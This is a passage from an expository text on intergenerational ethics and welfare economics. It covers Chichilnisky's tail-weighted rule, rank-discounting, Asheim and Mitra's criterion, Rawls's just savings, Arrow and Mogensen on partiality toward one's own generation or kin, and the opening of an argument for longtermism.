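Suppose people can either use up a resource, which gives them 9 units a year for a century and 1 unit a year forever after, or conserve it and have 5 units every year. At a discount rate of 1%, using it up has a D of 6.04 and an L of 1, while conserving it scores 5 on both. Using it up is therefore better if α is below about 21%, and conserving it is better if α is higher. At 3%, the threshold is about 47%. If α is above 50%, conserving it is better at any discount rate, however long the good years would last. So the rule can represent the view that no finite period of prosperity makes up for a permanent decline.

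Chichilnisky gives the example of an economy that can produce nothing without trees. If people don't limit their cutting for the first N periods, the trees die out K periods later. For every discount factor, there are values of N and K for which letting the forest die gives the highest discounted sum of utility. With enough weight on the tail of the utility stream, the best plan saves the forest.

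The tail term is harder to specify for streams that never settle down. Chichilnisky extends the term to these streams using a theorem that guarantees a suitable extension exists but doesn't identify one. A planner could instead use the lowest level that welfare keeps returning to. This is explicit, but the rule then no longer satisfies independence.

### Who the tail term leaves out

Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that the rule can't be impartial between generations. Its weights shrink towards zero, so swapping the welfare of an early generation with that of a much later one usually changes the score. Chichilnisky describes her axioms as treating the present and the future equally, but "the future" here doesn't mean any particular people, because everyone who will ever live belongs to some generation and no single generation's welfare affects the tail term.

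Suppose welfare would otherwise be 5 units every year. A policy raises it to 5.01 for a thousand years, then lowers it to 0 for a million years, after which it returns to 5 forever. At a discount rate of 1%, the policy raises D by about 0.01 and leaves L unchanged, so it scores higher than doing nothing under the rule for every α below 1. Most people who worry about discounting would object to this result as strongly as to any that a discounted sum produces.

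The tail term also has no effect if the long run is the same under every plan. If humanity faces a constant risk of extinction, it will eventually die out, so L is zero whatever anyone does and only the discounted part matters. Gale's cake is similar, because it cannot support any positive level of consumption forever. Chichilnisky cites a proof by Geoffrey Heal that the best division of the cake is the same as under discounting alone. If people also benefit from the cake that remains, as they might from a standing forest, the best plan leaves some of it forever, and the amount depends on the weight given to the tail term.

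A tail term can ignore half the generations in an infinite future. In *Intergenerational Choice*, Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky (1999) describe a rule that satisfies both axioms even though its tail term depends only on even-numbered generations. They illustrate the problem by letting odd numbers stand for people living after a meteorite strike and even numbers for people living in the same years without one. The rule then gives no long-run weight to what happens after a strike.

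No rule can give long-run weight to every infinite group of generations. To prove this, we label each generation with a different fraction, as in Basu and Mitra's proof. For every number between 0 and 1, we choose a sequence of fractions that approaches it, and the generations with those labels form a group. Any two of these groups share only finitely many generations, so each would need its own share of the tail's weight. But there are too many groups for a finite total to give each one a positive share. Baryshnikov and Chichilnisky suggest protecting only groups that share a history, such as everyone who lives after a particular event. This is possible, but somebody has to decide which events matter and how to divide the weight among them.

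### The switch that can always wait

A more practical objection is that the rule often has no best plan. Suppose an overfished fishery provides 5 units of welfare a year. If people stop fishing for ten years, they get nothing during that time, but the stock recovers and provides 6 units a year forever. The discount rate is 5% and α is 10%.

| When the fishery closes | D | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
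| Now | 3.68 | 6 | 3.92 |
| In 50 years | 4.89 | 6 | 4.997 |
| In 100 years | 4.99 | 6 | 5.091 |
| In 200 years | 4.9999 | 6 | 5.0999 |
| Never | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The tail term is the same for every closing date, but the discounted loss from closing shrinks as the date moves later. Closing later is therefore always better, yet never closing is worse than closing in a hundred years. As in Koopmans's postponed splurge, each generation has a reason to leave the sacrifice to a later one.

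Asheim and Ekeland prove that the same thing happens in Ramsey's model of saving when the discount rate is constant, so the rule has no best plan there. Ekeland, Long and Zhou (2015), in *A new class of problems in the calculus of variations*, show that the problem is worse if the welfare people can sustain has no upper limit, because for any score, however high, some plan reaches it. The eye-operations fund is an example if we count operations as welfare. The community can pay for five operations a year forever, or reinvest the interest for a century and then pay for about 657 a year. At a discount rate of 6%, discounting alone favours starting now. But with even 1% of the weight on the tail, starting now scores 5, waiting a century scores about 8.5, and waiting two centuries scores far more.

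Removing the discounted part doesn't help. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Sustainable Use of Renewable Resources*, study the "green golden rule", the highest level of welfare that people can sustain when they value both consumption and the remaining resource. A planner who cares only about the long run wants to reach this level but has no reason to prefer one route to it over another. Beltratti and colleagues call this a weakness, since some routes provide far more welfare along the way, and find that in general no route is best.

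The rule also fails the test for horizon-independence. Chichilnisky explains the tail term by analogy with a finite list of generations, where a planner would discount as usual but add extra weight for the last generation. With a distant end date, this planner would keep fishing, close the fishery for the ten years before the last one, and reopen it for the last year. Moving the end date even later doesn't change the advice for this year, which is to keep fishing. But it keeps postponing the closure, so the plan approaches one in which the fishery never closes, which is what the planner would have chosen without any weight on the tail.

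### What it costs to get a best plan

Chichilnisky (2009) gives an existence theorem for optimizing under the rule, but no such theorem can cover cases like the fishery unless the problem is changed. One change is to let the discount rate fall to zero. Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, argues that sustainable preferences imply such a falling rate in a standard model of a renewable resource. She adds that a falling rate fits experiments in which people distinguish less between successive periods the more distant those periods are.

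Suppose the weight on welfare in year t is (40/(40 + t))². The discount rate starts at about 5% and falls towards zero, but the weights still have a finite sum. The best plan is to close the fishery in year 65, when the rate has fallen to just under 2%. Further delay no longer improves the plan, because the discount rate is then low enough for the gains from closing, as counted in the discounted part, to justify the sacrifice.

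This works, but the tail term no longer affects the choice, since year 65 would be best under the discounted part alone. As with the flood barrier, people who apply the same weights afresh in year 65 will postpone the closure again. A constant discount rate doesn't prevent such reversals under Chichilnisky's rule either. As Asheim and Ekeland point out, the weight on any given year rises as that year approaches, while the weight on the infinite future stays the same.

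Another option is to restrict the plans that people may consider. Figuieres and Tidball (2012), in *Sustainable exploitation of a natural resource*, allow only mixtures of the plan that is best under discounting and the plan that leads to the green golden rule. They show that a best mixture exists under fairly weak conditions, and that in some cases the restriction wastes nothing. But it excludes plans that the rule ranks higher. In a crude version for the fishery, people could close it only now or never, and they would close it now if α is above 57% and never if it is lower. The ban on later closures needs a separate justification, because later closures score higher under the rule.

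Asheim and Ekeland give up looking for a best plan and ask what each generation would do if it knew how later generations would respond. They look for an equilibrium, a policy that no generation wants to depart from if it expects the others to follow it. The policy depends only on how much of the resource or capital is left.

In these equilibria, the tail term can protect an existing stock. Consuming one more unit of it brings a single benefit but gives up the unit's yearly return afterwards. Under discounting alone, at a rate of 5%, this is worthwhile whenever the return is below 5%. If later generations will not rebuild the stock, the loss is permanent, so it also lowers the tail term. With α at 20%, consuming the unit is then worthwhile only if the return is below 4%, which is (1 − α) times the discount rate.

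With the tail term, a society that starts with little capital and high returns saves exactly as much as it would under discounting alone, because each generation can leave any extra saving for the next to do. Asheim and Ekeland find this attractive because people help later generations who would otherwise be worse off than they are, but have no unlimited duty to enrich those who will be better off.

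This is probably the most useful reply, but its advice depends on what generations expect of each other. Ekeland and colleagues find a continuous range of equilibria, each with a different amount of the resource left in the long run. Asheim and Ekeland narrow this down to one outcome by assuming that each generation coordinates on nearly the best equilibrium and expects later generations to do the same. Generations centuries apart can't communicate, so they may not manage to coordinate this way.

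### How much weight the tail should have

Chichilnisky's axioms allow any α strictly between 0 and 1. Drawing on work by Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, Asheim and Ekeland describe the rule as a compromise between a person who discounts the future and one who doesn't, with α as the weight given to the one who doesn't. Someone who finds pure time preference unjustified would have no obvious reason to give the discounter any weight, except to avoid the problems with setting α to 1.

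Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, deliberately make the future a dictator. Their "patient preferences" are unaffected by changes to any finite number of periods. To justify these preferences, they start with a society that will end at an unknown date, divide its expected total welfare by its expected lifespan, and then let the expected end date move further and further away.

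In a standard model of a fishery, these preferences lead to the golden rule level of consumption. Planners whose expected end date is distant but finite can get almost the same average. In the simpler example above, patient preferences favour closing the fishery, but rank closing it now and closing it in a million years equally. Nakamura shows that rankings based on long-run averages are compatible with the catching-up criterion, which is closely related to overtaking and could break such ties. Closing now would then be best, because people would lose 50 units over ten years and recover them over the next fifty, while every year of delay would lose one unit for good.

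Patient preferences are less helpful when people can wait for a longer reward. In an example that Khan and Stinchcombe take from earlier work, people can wait as long as they like and then collect 1 unit a year for about as many years as they waited. If the end date is 100 years away, the best plan is to wait about 50 years and collect for 50, for an average of about half a unit a year. If it is 1,000 years away, the best plan is to wait about 500. But over an infinite future, every plan has a long-run average of zero, so collecting for a million years is no better than never collecting.

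The same happens with extinction. For many patient preferences, including those based on the worst long-run average, Khan and Stinchcombe prove that if welfare stays constant until humanity dies out, its value is that level multiplied by the probability that humanity never dies out. Under these preferences, a policy that ends humanity within a century is no worse than one that ends it after a billion years. They note that dividing by society's expected lifespan hides the benefit of extending it. When a decision affects how long society will last, they suggest comparing expected totals instead, which gives great value to anything that postpones the end.

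## Giving weight to the worse off instead of to the earlier

Constant discount rates, falling rates and Chichilnisky's rule all give people alive today extra weight because they come first. But the people Arrow and Rawls wanted to protect from heavy saving were also poorer than the people they would be saving for. A planner could protect them for that reason instead, and would then owe the same protection to any later generation that turned out poorer than ours.

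### A higher σ and maximin

The simplest way to favour poorer generations is to raise σ. With a constant return and no discounting, people save 1/σ of their income, which is only 10% if σ is 10 and 1% if it is 100. But such high values are hard to accept in other decisions. If σ is 10, an extra pound for one person counts less than a thousandth as much as an extra pound for someone half as rich.

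σ may describe only how quickly extra money stops improving someone's life. Prioritarians go further and give less weight to welfare itself when it goes to people who are already better off. Dasgupta doubts that this deserves to be a separate principle, because a utilitarian who dislikes inequality in consumption already values an extra pound less if a richer person gets it. For saving decisions, the two views can lead to the same plan. They come apart over the eye operations, which may do a rich patient as much good as a poor one. A prioritarian would still give more weight to the poorer patient's operation.

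Maximin is the most extreme way to favour the worse off, because it ranks streams only by the welfare of the worst-off generation. Suppose a poor society can either have 1.5 units of welfare in every generation or have the first generation save, which leaves that generation with 1 unit and gives every later one 3. Under maximin the society should not save, even if every later generation would get 3 million. The same is true under leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off generations, then the third, and so on. Asheim and Mitra (2008) point out in *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth* that leximin may keep a society poor forever if it starts with little capital. Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with maximin, used a separate principle for saving.

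At the opposite extreme is the undiscounted sum, which Arrow rejected because it demands so much saving.

### Discounting by rank

A rule between these extremes is rank-discounted utilitarianism, which Zuber and Asheim (2011), in *Justifying social discounting*, proposed. The planner lists the generations from worst off to best off, ignoring their dates, and discounts by position in the list:

W = (1 − β) × (u₍₁₎ + βu₍₂₎ + β²u₍₃₎ + …)

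Here u₍₁₎ is the welfare of the worst-off generation, u₍₂₎ that of the second worst-off, and so on. Each position gets β times the weight of the one before it, where β is between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 1 − β makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose β is 0.9, and one generation has 1 unit of welfare while all the others have 3.

| Stream | Ordinary discounting | Rank-discounting |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 3, 3, …) | 2.82 | 2.80 |
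| (1, 3, 3, 3, …) | 2.80 | 2.80 |

With ordinary discounting, the outcome is slightly better if the bad generation comes second. With rank-discounting, the order makes no difference, because both lists become (1, 3, 3, 3, …) after sorting.

The second stream is also the one the poor society could reach by saving. It scores 2.80, against 1.5 for not saving, so at this value of β the first generation should make the sacrifice. It should refuse only if β is below 0.25. As β approaches zero, rank-discounting approaches maximin. *A complete and strongly anonymous leximin relation on infinite streams* (Asheim and Zuber, 2012) shows that the exact limit is a version of leximin.

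If welfare never falls, the generations are already in order from worst off to best off, so rank-discounting and ordinary discounting give the same score. For any other stream, sorting moves the worst-off generations to the positions with the most weight, which can only lower the score. So if the best plan under ordinary discounting never lets welfare fall, no other plan can beat it under rank-discounting.

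An impartial rule can therefore limit saving just as discounting does. In Dasgupta's simple economy with σ = 1, if the weights fall by 3% from each rank to the next, people should save 40% of their output, as they should with an ordinary discount rate of 3%. The planner can justify the 3% by a dislike of inequality, without claiming that earlier people matter more. But a rank discount rate of 0.1% would still require people to save 98%, so the planner has to decide how much inequality matters.

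The two methods give different results when ordinary discounting would make later people poorer. Suppose the household that earns 5% on its wealth has logarithmic utility and discounts at 6%. Under ordinary discounting, its consumption falls by about 0.9% a year and reaches 39% of its original level after a century. Under rank-discounting at the same rate, it lives off its returns and consumes the same amount every year.

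Rank-discounting can also lead the community to spread its eye operations over time, which no constant discount rate could do. At a rank discount rate of 6%, the community treats the same number of patients every year, because any year with fewer operations would move to the front of the list. It treats about 5.2 patients a year with a 50-year horizon and about 4.8 with a 100-year horizon, and the number settles at just under 4.8 as the horizon grows. The plan is therefore horizon-independent, and in the limit it wastes no money and neglects nobody. This works only if the rank discount rate is higher than the return. At 4%, the community again waits until the end date, however distant it is.

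Rank-discounting also gives a best plan for the overfished fishery, which had no best closing date under Chichilnisky's rule. The ten years without fish are the worst ten years whenever they come, so postponing them gains nothing and delays the reward. The best plan is to close the fishery now if the rank discount rate is below about 1.8%, and never to close it if the rate is higher.

### Ignoring the present when it is better off

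Asheim and Mitra developed a related rule, sustainable discounted utilitarianism, which keeps the generations in order of date. The planner compares the present generation's welfare, u₀, with the score of everything that follows, W₁:

- If u₀ is no higher than W₁, the score is (1 − β)u₀ + βW₁, as in ordinary discounting.
- If u₀ is higher than W₁, the score is simply W₁, and the present generation's welfare doesn't count.

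For the stream (3, 1, 3, 3, …) with β at 0.9, everything after the first generation scores 2.80. The first generation has more than that, so the whole stream also scores 2.80. However, the rule isn't impartial, because it gives (2, 1, 3, 3, …) a score of 2.72 and (1, 2, 3, 3, …) a score of 2.71. Rank-discounting gives both 2.71.

The main ethical condition behind the rule is Hammond Equity for the Future. Suppose the present generation has 10 units and every later one will have 4. If the present generation gives up 5 units, every later one gains 0.1. The present generation would still be better off than any later one, so the condition requires that the sacrifice doesn't make things worse. Asheim and Mitra argue that both egalitarians and utilitarians can accept this, but utilitarians can do so only if there are enough later generations. If only 40 follow, they gain 4 units in total, which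 is less than the 5 the present generation loses.

The rule belongs to the class described in *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions*, so it avoids dictatorship of the present even though it has no separate term for the long run.

Asheim and Mitra tested the rule in an economy that needs both machinery and an exhaustible resource and could sustain some constant level of consumption forever. Consumption eventually falls towards zero with ordinary discounting at any constant rate, and grows without limit if there is no discounting. Under their rule, people save and grow richer while capital is productive, then hold consumption constant from some date on. Zuber and Asheim found that rank-discounting leads to the same plan.

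The results are similar in Ramsey's model with diminishing returns. A society with little capital should follow the ordinary discounted plan and build up its capital, while one with plenty should keep consumption constant. The poorest generations therefore do all the saving. Discounting limits how much they have to give up, but they still have to save, whereas under maximin their poverty would excuse them.

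### Generations above the floor

Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that any impartial score violates the Pareto principle in some cases. Rank-discounting violates it for generations above the long-run floor, the lowest level that welfare keeps returning to. Such a generation has infinitely many worse-off generations ahead of it in the list, so it never gets a position and its welfare has no weight. The stream (10, 5, 5, 5, …) scores 5, the same as if the first generation also had 5.

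In *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, Lauwers (2011) objects that this ignores far too many people. If welfare repeats the pattern 1, 9, 9, 9 forever, the stream scores 1, so a constant stream of 1.1 ranks higher. In his main example, nearly every generation in one stream has a million units, while nearly every generation in another has less than 1. Both streams contain the same levels in a different order, so they score the same. If one generation in the second stream then gains a hundredth of a unit, that stream ranks above the first.

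The problem comes from allowing rearrangements of infinitely many generations at once. Lauwers would allow only those that preserve the frequency of each welfare level. But he stresses that rank-discounting avoids the problem when welfare never falls. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Maximal sensitivity under Strong Anonymity*, show that the problem isn't unique to rank-discounting. If every rearrangement is allowed and four further axioms hold, a gain for one generation can count only if all but finitely many others are better off than it by some minimum amount.

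Ignoring everyone above the floor also makes both rules useless in some familiar cases. However people divide Gale's cake, the slices must shrink towards nothing, so the floor is zero and every division scores the same as leaving the cake uneaten. The same happens if the community has to spend its whole fund in a single year. Any human history that ends in extinction would also score zero if a planner recorded zero welfare for every year afterwards. Leaving those years out avoids this, but the planner then needs a way to compare lists of different lengths.

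### Changing plans and counting the dead

Zuber and Asheim acknowledge that rank-discounting can be time inconsistent. Suppose β is 0.5 and the first generation has 3 units under both plans. Plan A gives later generations (1, 6, 6, 6, …), and plan B gives them (2, 3, 6, 6, …). Today B scores 2.875 and A scores 2.75, so B is better. Once the first generation has gone, A scores 3.5 and B scores 3.25, so the next generation would switch to A, although only the date has changed.

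Later planners could avoid this by keeping the first generation on the list. But then a choice between A and B would depend on how well off dead people had been, which seems irrelevant to what people should do now. This may matter less in practice, because if every past generation was poorer than anyone the decision could affect, counting them moves everyone else down the list by the same number of places and doesn't change how the options compare. Consumption never falls in the best plans in the growth models, so those plans are time consistent for the same reason.

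Uncertainty can bring the problem back. Dietz and Asheim (2012), in *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, give an example with β at 0.5. A safe policy provides 1 unit in every period. A risky policy provides 1 unit in periods 0, 1 and 2, and then, with equal probability, either 5 units in every later period or nothing in any of them. They score each possible future separately and then take the average. In period 0 the risky policy scores 1.5 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, an average of 0.75, which is worse than the safe policy's score of 1. In period 2 the risky policy averages 1.5 and is now better than the safe one, even though nobody has learned anything new.

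The scores change because the rule ignores the good years before a collapse, and by period 2 fewer of those years remain. The planner could instead average each period's welfare before applying the rule, which would make the risky policy better from the start. Dietz and Asheim reject this because different people will exist in the two futures, so nobody faces the average.

### A rich future and a ruined one

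If people keep getting richer, rank-discounting gives the distant future as little weight as ordinary discounting does. Suppose the rank discount rate is 1%, and welfare rises steadily from 5 units to 10 over 500 years and then stays there. It would not be worth giving up even three-quarters of a unit this year to raise everyone after year 500 from 10 units to 11 forever.

A loss that leaves distant people poor, however, lowers the score substantially. If welfare falls permanently to 4 after year 500, the score drops from about 6 to 4, while a discounted average would fall by only 0.04. Rank-discounting also rejects the policy with a million years at zero welfare that Chichilnisky's rule favoured, because those years fill the first million places in the list.

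This position is reasonable for someone who cares mainly about preventing poverty. But anyone who thinks an enormous future benefit should matter a great deal, even when it goes to people who are already well off, will find it no better than discounting.

Rank is also a crude measure of how much better off people are. Suppose welfare rises by only a thousandth of one percent over the next thousand years. At a rank discount rate of 1%, people at the end of that period get about 1/20,000 of the weight of people today. Raising σ instead avoids this, because the weights then depend on the size of the gap in welfare and would be almost equal.

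### Climate policy

Rank-discounting changes what the dispute between Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus is about. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Stern's values give a consumption discount rate of 2.1%, while the values Zuber and Asheim use for Nordhaus (a δ of 1.5% and a σ of 2) give 5.5%. A planner who strongly dislikes inequality would side with Nordhaus, because cutting emissions quickly would make poorer people pay to help richer ones.

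The answer reverses if climate change makes later people poorer. Suppose consumption falls by 1% a year for 50 years, then rises above its starting level. With Nordhaus's values, ordinary discounting gives a rate of −0.5% during the decline, while rank-discounting gives −3.5%. Under rank-discounting, an extra pound in the fiftieth year counts for about five and a half times as much as one in the first.

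Dietz and Asheim applied sustainable discounted utilitarianism to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. They ran it with 1,000 random combinations of values for eight uncertain quantities, including how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. They allowed for more severe damage at high temperatures than Nordhaus had, and set the discount rate at 2% and σ at 2. They then compared two limits on carbon dioxide with doing nothing extra. The table gives the average benefit as a percentage change in a constant level of consumption.

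| Limit on carbon dioxide | Ordinary discounting | Sustainable discounted utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the pre-industrial level | +0.20% | +4.70% |
| One and a half times that level | −0.67% | +3.83% |

The stricter limit is therefore harmful under ordinary discounting but clearly worthwhile under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, where its benefit stays positive even at discount rates of up to 5%. This result comes from fewer than 5% of the runs, in which the damage is so severe that later generations end up poorer than earlier ones. In most runs people keep getting richer and the rules largely agree.

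These figures depend partly on the model's end date, 2395, after which it assumes that consumption stays at its final level forever. Under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, no consumption stream can score higher than a constant stream at its final level. If consumption is still falling in 2395, a later end date would therefore lower the score further. This effect matters most in the few disastrous runs that produce the large benefits.

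World averages also hide people who become poorer while others become richer. In *Priority for the Worse Off and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2016) used RICE, a related model that divides the world into regions, and found that an undiscounted prioritarian sum gives a substantially different social cost of carbon from discounted utilitarianism. Dietz and Asheim expect their rule to matter much more in models that separate the groups most at risk, such as farmers on poor land in Africa and people on low-lying coasts in Asia.

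## How much sacrifice the living can be asked to make

Rank-discounting and the other criteria determine which future is best, but not how much people are obliged to give up to bring it about. Philosophers were uneasy about sacrifices for posterity long before economists had formulas for them.

### Builders, caryatids and jam

Immanuel Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Purpose* (1784), found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones. He compared history to a building that many generations work on but only the last is lucky enough to live in. His unease is about who benefits, and it would remain even if everyone knew when the building would be finished and each generation's share of the work were light. Kant accepted the arrangement as puzzling but unavoidable, because individuals die and the species needs many generations to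 develop its reason.

In *From the Other Shore* (1850), the Russian writer Alexander Herzen asked, more angrily, whether the living should have to serve as caryatids, the carved figures that hold up a floor, so that other people can dance on it one day. He called an infinitely distant goal a trap, and thought that workers should at least get their wages or some pleasure from the work. Unlike Kant's building, which has final occupants, the goal Herzen objected to keeps receding. It resembles Koopmans's postponed splurge, in which every generation makes sacrifices for a benefit that none of them receives.

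In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes criticized the "purposive" man, who loves not his cat but his cat's kittens, and really only the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. Keynes objected that someone who values everything for what it leads to never gets around to enjoying anything. He did not claim that later people matter less, and he wasn't against saving, which he expected to help solve humanity's economic problem within about a century, after which people could relax.

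### Rawls's just savings principle

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls thought the feelings behind Kant's and Herzen's complaints were natural but misplaced. Later people can't enrich earlier ones, and since nobody can change this, Rawls held that it is neither just nor unjust. But a generation can treat its successors unjustly by leaving them too little, or be asked to leave them too much.

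To find a fair amount of saving, Rawls imagined people choosing a principle without knowing which generation they belong to. They can't use maximin, because under it the first and poorest generation would save nothing. In the later version of his theory, they choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

Rawls thought they would choose a schedule of saving rates, under which a poor society would save little and a richer one more. This saving is meant to establish just institutions and secure people's basic liberties. Once a society has done this, it no longer has a duty to add to its capital, but it must still maintain its institutions and the wealth they depend on. It may keep getting richer if it wants to, though Rawls stressed that a just society need not be very rich.

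This is a good answer to Herzen because people can reach the goal. It doesn't depend on an arbitrary end date, since the duty to accumulate stops when society reaches a certain condition. It doesn't depend on discounting either. Mogensen quotes Rawls as rejecting pure time preference outright, although Rawls was not a utilitarian.

The principle doesn't determine how fast a society should reach the wealth it needs for just institutions. Suppose a society must double its present output to support them, and capital always earns 5%. It will reach that level in about 139 years if it saves 10% of its output, 47 years if it saves 30%, and 21 years if it saves two-thirds. Rawls doubted that anyone could give precise limits for the savings rate.

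Some people will also find the principle too lax once a society is just. The duty to save wouldn't require such a society to give up 1% of one year's income, even if doing so would make every later generation ten times better off. The duty does cover preventing a catastrophe, because a society that dies out can't maintain its institutions.

### Extra weight for whoever is deciding

Arrow had argued that treating generations equally demands too much saving, but he was still drawn to the idea that they all count equally. Drawing on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he tried to accommodate both thoughts by proposing that people have obligations to themselves as well as to everyone else, so they need not comply fully with impartial morality. He had used a similar idea in 1981 to analyse how people share income with their contemporaries. In that analysis, each person cared most about their own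 welfare and weighted everyone else's equally.

Applied to generations, this means that each one tries to maximize

its own utility + β × (the sum of all later generations' utilities)

where β is between 0 and 1. Only the generation making the decision gets extra weight. People born in a hundred years count exactly as much as people born in a thousand. Arrow cites a survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues in which people gave benefits a hundred years away only slightly more weight than benefits two hundred years away. At a constant discount rate of 1%, the earlier benefits would count for 2.7 times as much.

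Each generation, however, can decide only how much to leave to the next, which will then favour itself in turn. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, had already analysed this as a game between generations. Arrow describes in words how this game leads the generations, when σ is constant, to save roughly as if they discounted the future at a constant rate, even though none of them does.

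A simple version shows why. Suppose each generation consumes part of its wealth, and the rest grows by a factor R before the next generation inherits it. In equilibrium, every generation passes on the same share, s, and none could do better by its own standards, given what later generations will do. If σ is above 1, the share satisfies

s^σ = R^(1−σ) × (β + (1 − β)s)

A single planner who multiplied the weight on each successive generation by a constant factor d would instead choose the share for which

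s^σ = R^(1−σ) × d

The two shares are equal when d = β + (1 − β)s, and this value of d is below 1 whenever β is below 1. The table applies these formulas to generations 30 years apart, with a return of 5% a year and σ = 1.5. The last column gives the share of output that people would have to save every year for the economy to grow equally fast.

| Weight on each later generation (β) | Share of wealth passed on | Equivalent discount rate | Equivalent yearly saving |
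|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.9% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.1% | 25% |

A generation that counts itself twice as much as any other behaves almost as if it had the 1% discount rate that Arrow tentatively recommended. By its own standards, every generation would prefer an agreement under which all of them pass on 56% instead of 51%, but no generation can force the next one to keep it.

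With these numbers, the share of wealth that the first generation should pass on also levels off as the planning horizon grows. With β at 0.5, the share is 28% if there are two generations in all, 44% if there are four, and 50.5% if there are ten. But this levelling off relies on σ being above 1. With logarithmic utility, the first of ten generations passes on 82%, the first of a hundred 98%, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.

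Extra weight of this size doesn't help the community with the eye operations either. If it waits 30 years, its fund will pay for 432 operations instead of 100. Even at half weight, those count for as much as 216 operations now, so each generation has a reason to wait. Arrow's own example of an investment open only to the first generation is also a problem, because its infinite total gain is still infinite when multiplied by one half, or by one thousandth.

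The equivalent discount rate is also easy to misuse. Arrow's argument depends on later generations being able to reverse today's investments, for example by consuming the capital. Suppose that burying some waste today will kill people in 500 years, whatever anyone does in the meantime. With β at 0.5, each of those deaths counts half as much as a death in the present generation. At the equivalent discount rate of 0.9%, it would count less than a hundredth as much. A government that accepts Arrow's ethical view should therefore use β to weigh irreversible harms, even if the equivalent discount rate describes how it saves.

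### Caring more about closer relatives

Arrow's rule lets a generation favour itself, but it treats children and remote descendants alike, whereas most people care more about their children. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, considers whether this partiality could justify pure time preference, a view he calls discounting for kinship. The next generation consists of our children, nephews and nieces, the one after that of our grandchildren and their cousins, and so on. If our reasons to favour relatives weaken as they become more distant, we may give each generation a little less weight than the one before.

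On this view, dates matter only because they are a rough guide to how closely people are related. The view doesn't imply that later people have a lower moral status. Mogensen points out that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else without thinking that other people are worth less.

In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit accepted that we might owe more to our children than to our grandchildren, but denied that this could justify an ordinary discount rate.

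His first objection was that family ties make no moral difference when our actions may inflict severe harm. Mogensen replies that they do seem to make a difference. Many people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the reasons against doing so would be much stronger if the one were your own child. He adds that large policies change who is born. After a few centuries, everyone affected by a climate policy may be someone who would never have existed without it. On some accounts, the policy can't have harmed these people, because it didn't make them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

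The trolley case shows that we have an additional reason not to harm our own children, but not that our reasons not to harm strangers are weak. A planner would need the second claim to discount severe harms heavily. The point about identity doesn't help the planner much either because, as Mogensen acknowledges, the suffering of people who owe their existence to our choices still matters, even if it is hard to say whether we harmed them.

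Parfit's other objection was that a discount rate for kinship should level off. He asked whether effects on the fifth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixth. In later work he added that we owe some concern to complete strangers and should not give our own descendants less than that, but a constant discount rate eventually does give them less.

Mogensen accepts that the discount rate must fall towards zero, but doesn't think this counts against discounting for kinship. A falling rate can lead later generations to abandon earlier plans. That might be irrational in one person, but a society is made up of different people at different times, with different children to care about. This seems a fair reply to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help officials who keep postponing a flood barrier, because the barrier protects nobody until it is built.

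Parfit's point about strangers also limits how low the weights can go. At 1.5% a year, people living 500 years from now would get 1/1,710 of our weight. To justify this by kinship, we would have to value a benefit to one of us more than the same benefit to each of 1,710 strangers alive today. Mogensen considers this excessive clan loyalty. Leaving aside the risk of extinction, Mogensen suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

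Kinship is also hard to use for setting policy. Many people in rich countries are equally unrelated to the present and future inhabitants of poor countries, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer helping poor people today over protecting the people who will live there later from climate change. And because everyone has different relatives, kinship can't provide a single discount rate for everyone.

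Mogensen answers that humanity as a whole may have reasons of partiality that no individual has. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two women can save exactly two people by working together. Neither woman has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both their children. Similarly, the people now alive are collectively the parents of the next generation and the ancestors of everyone after it.

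It is less clear that the world's population forms a group that can have reasons of this kind. The two women can at least agree on a rescue, but humanity has no shared way of making decisions. Mogensen raises this problem and leaves it open.

Mogensen credits the philosopher Alex Dietz with a good argument for keeping the limit on how low the weights can go, even if we think of humanity as one family to which no living person is a stranger. We might have discovered human beings on other planets, and the accident that we haven't shouldn't entitle us to care less about our descendants.

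Mogensen also distinguishes permitted partiality from required partiality. People may put their own welfare ahead of their descendants', but they don't have to. They should probably give some priority to closer descendants over more distant ones, though less than they are allowed to give. So a generation would have a lot of freedom to make large sacrifices for posterity.

Weighting people by kinship also doesn't protect a generation that doesn't want to make sacrifices. If the weights never fall below 1/500, a long enough future still outweighs everyone alive today, and the household with logarithmic utility still consumes a share that shrinks towards zero as its horizon grows. Mogensen agrees that his view doesn't rule out very great sacrifices. He notes that a higher σ or technical progress might rule them out, but that we may also have to accept that morality requires them.

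### Longtermism

Longtermists hold that the effects of our actions on the far future often matter most. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong version in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, which appeared in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*. In outline, the argument is:

1. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today.
2. Their welfare matters as much as ours.
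3. Some of the things we can do now, such as preventing human extinction, would predictably improve the far future.
4. So in many important decisions, the best option is the one that does most for the far future.

Suppose that 8 billion people will live in each century for the next million years, unless humanity dies out first. That makes 80 trillion people. If there is no later risk of extinction, reducing the risk this century by one in a billion saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If the money needed to do this could instead save 1,000 people today for certain, reducing the risk would be 80 times better.

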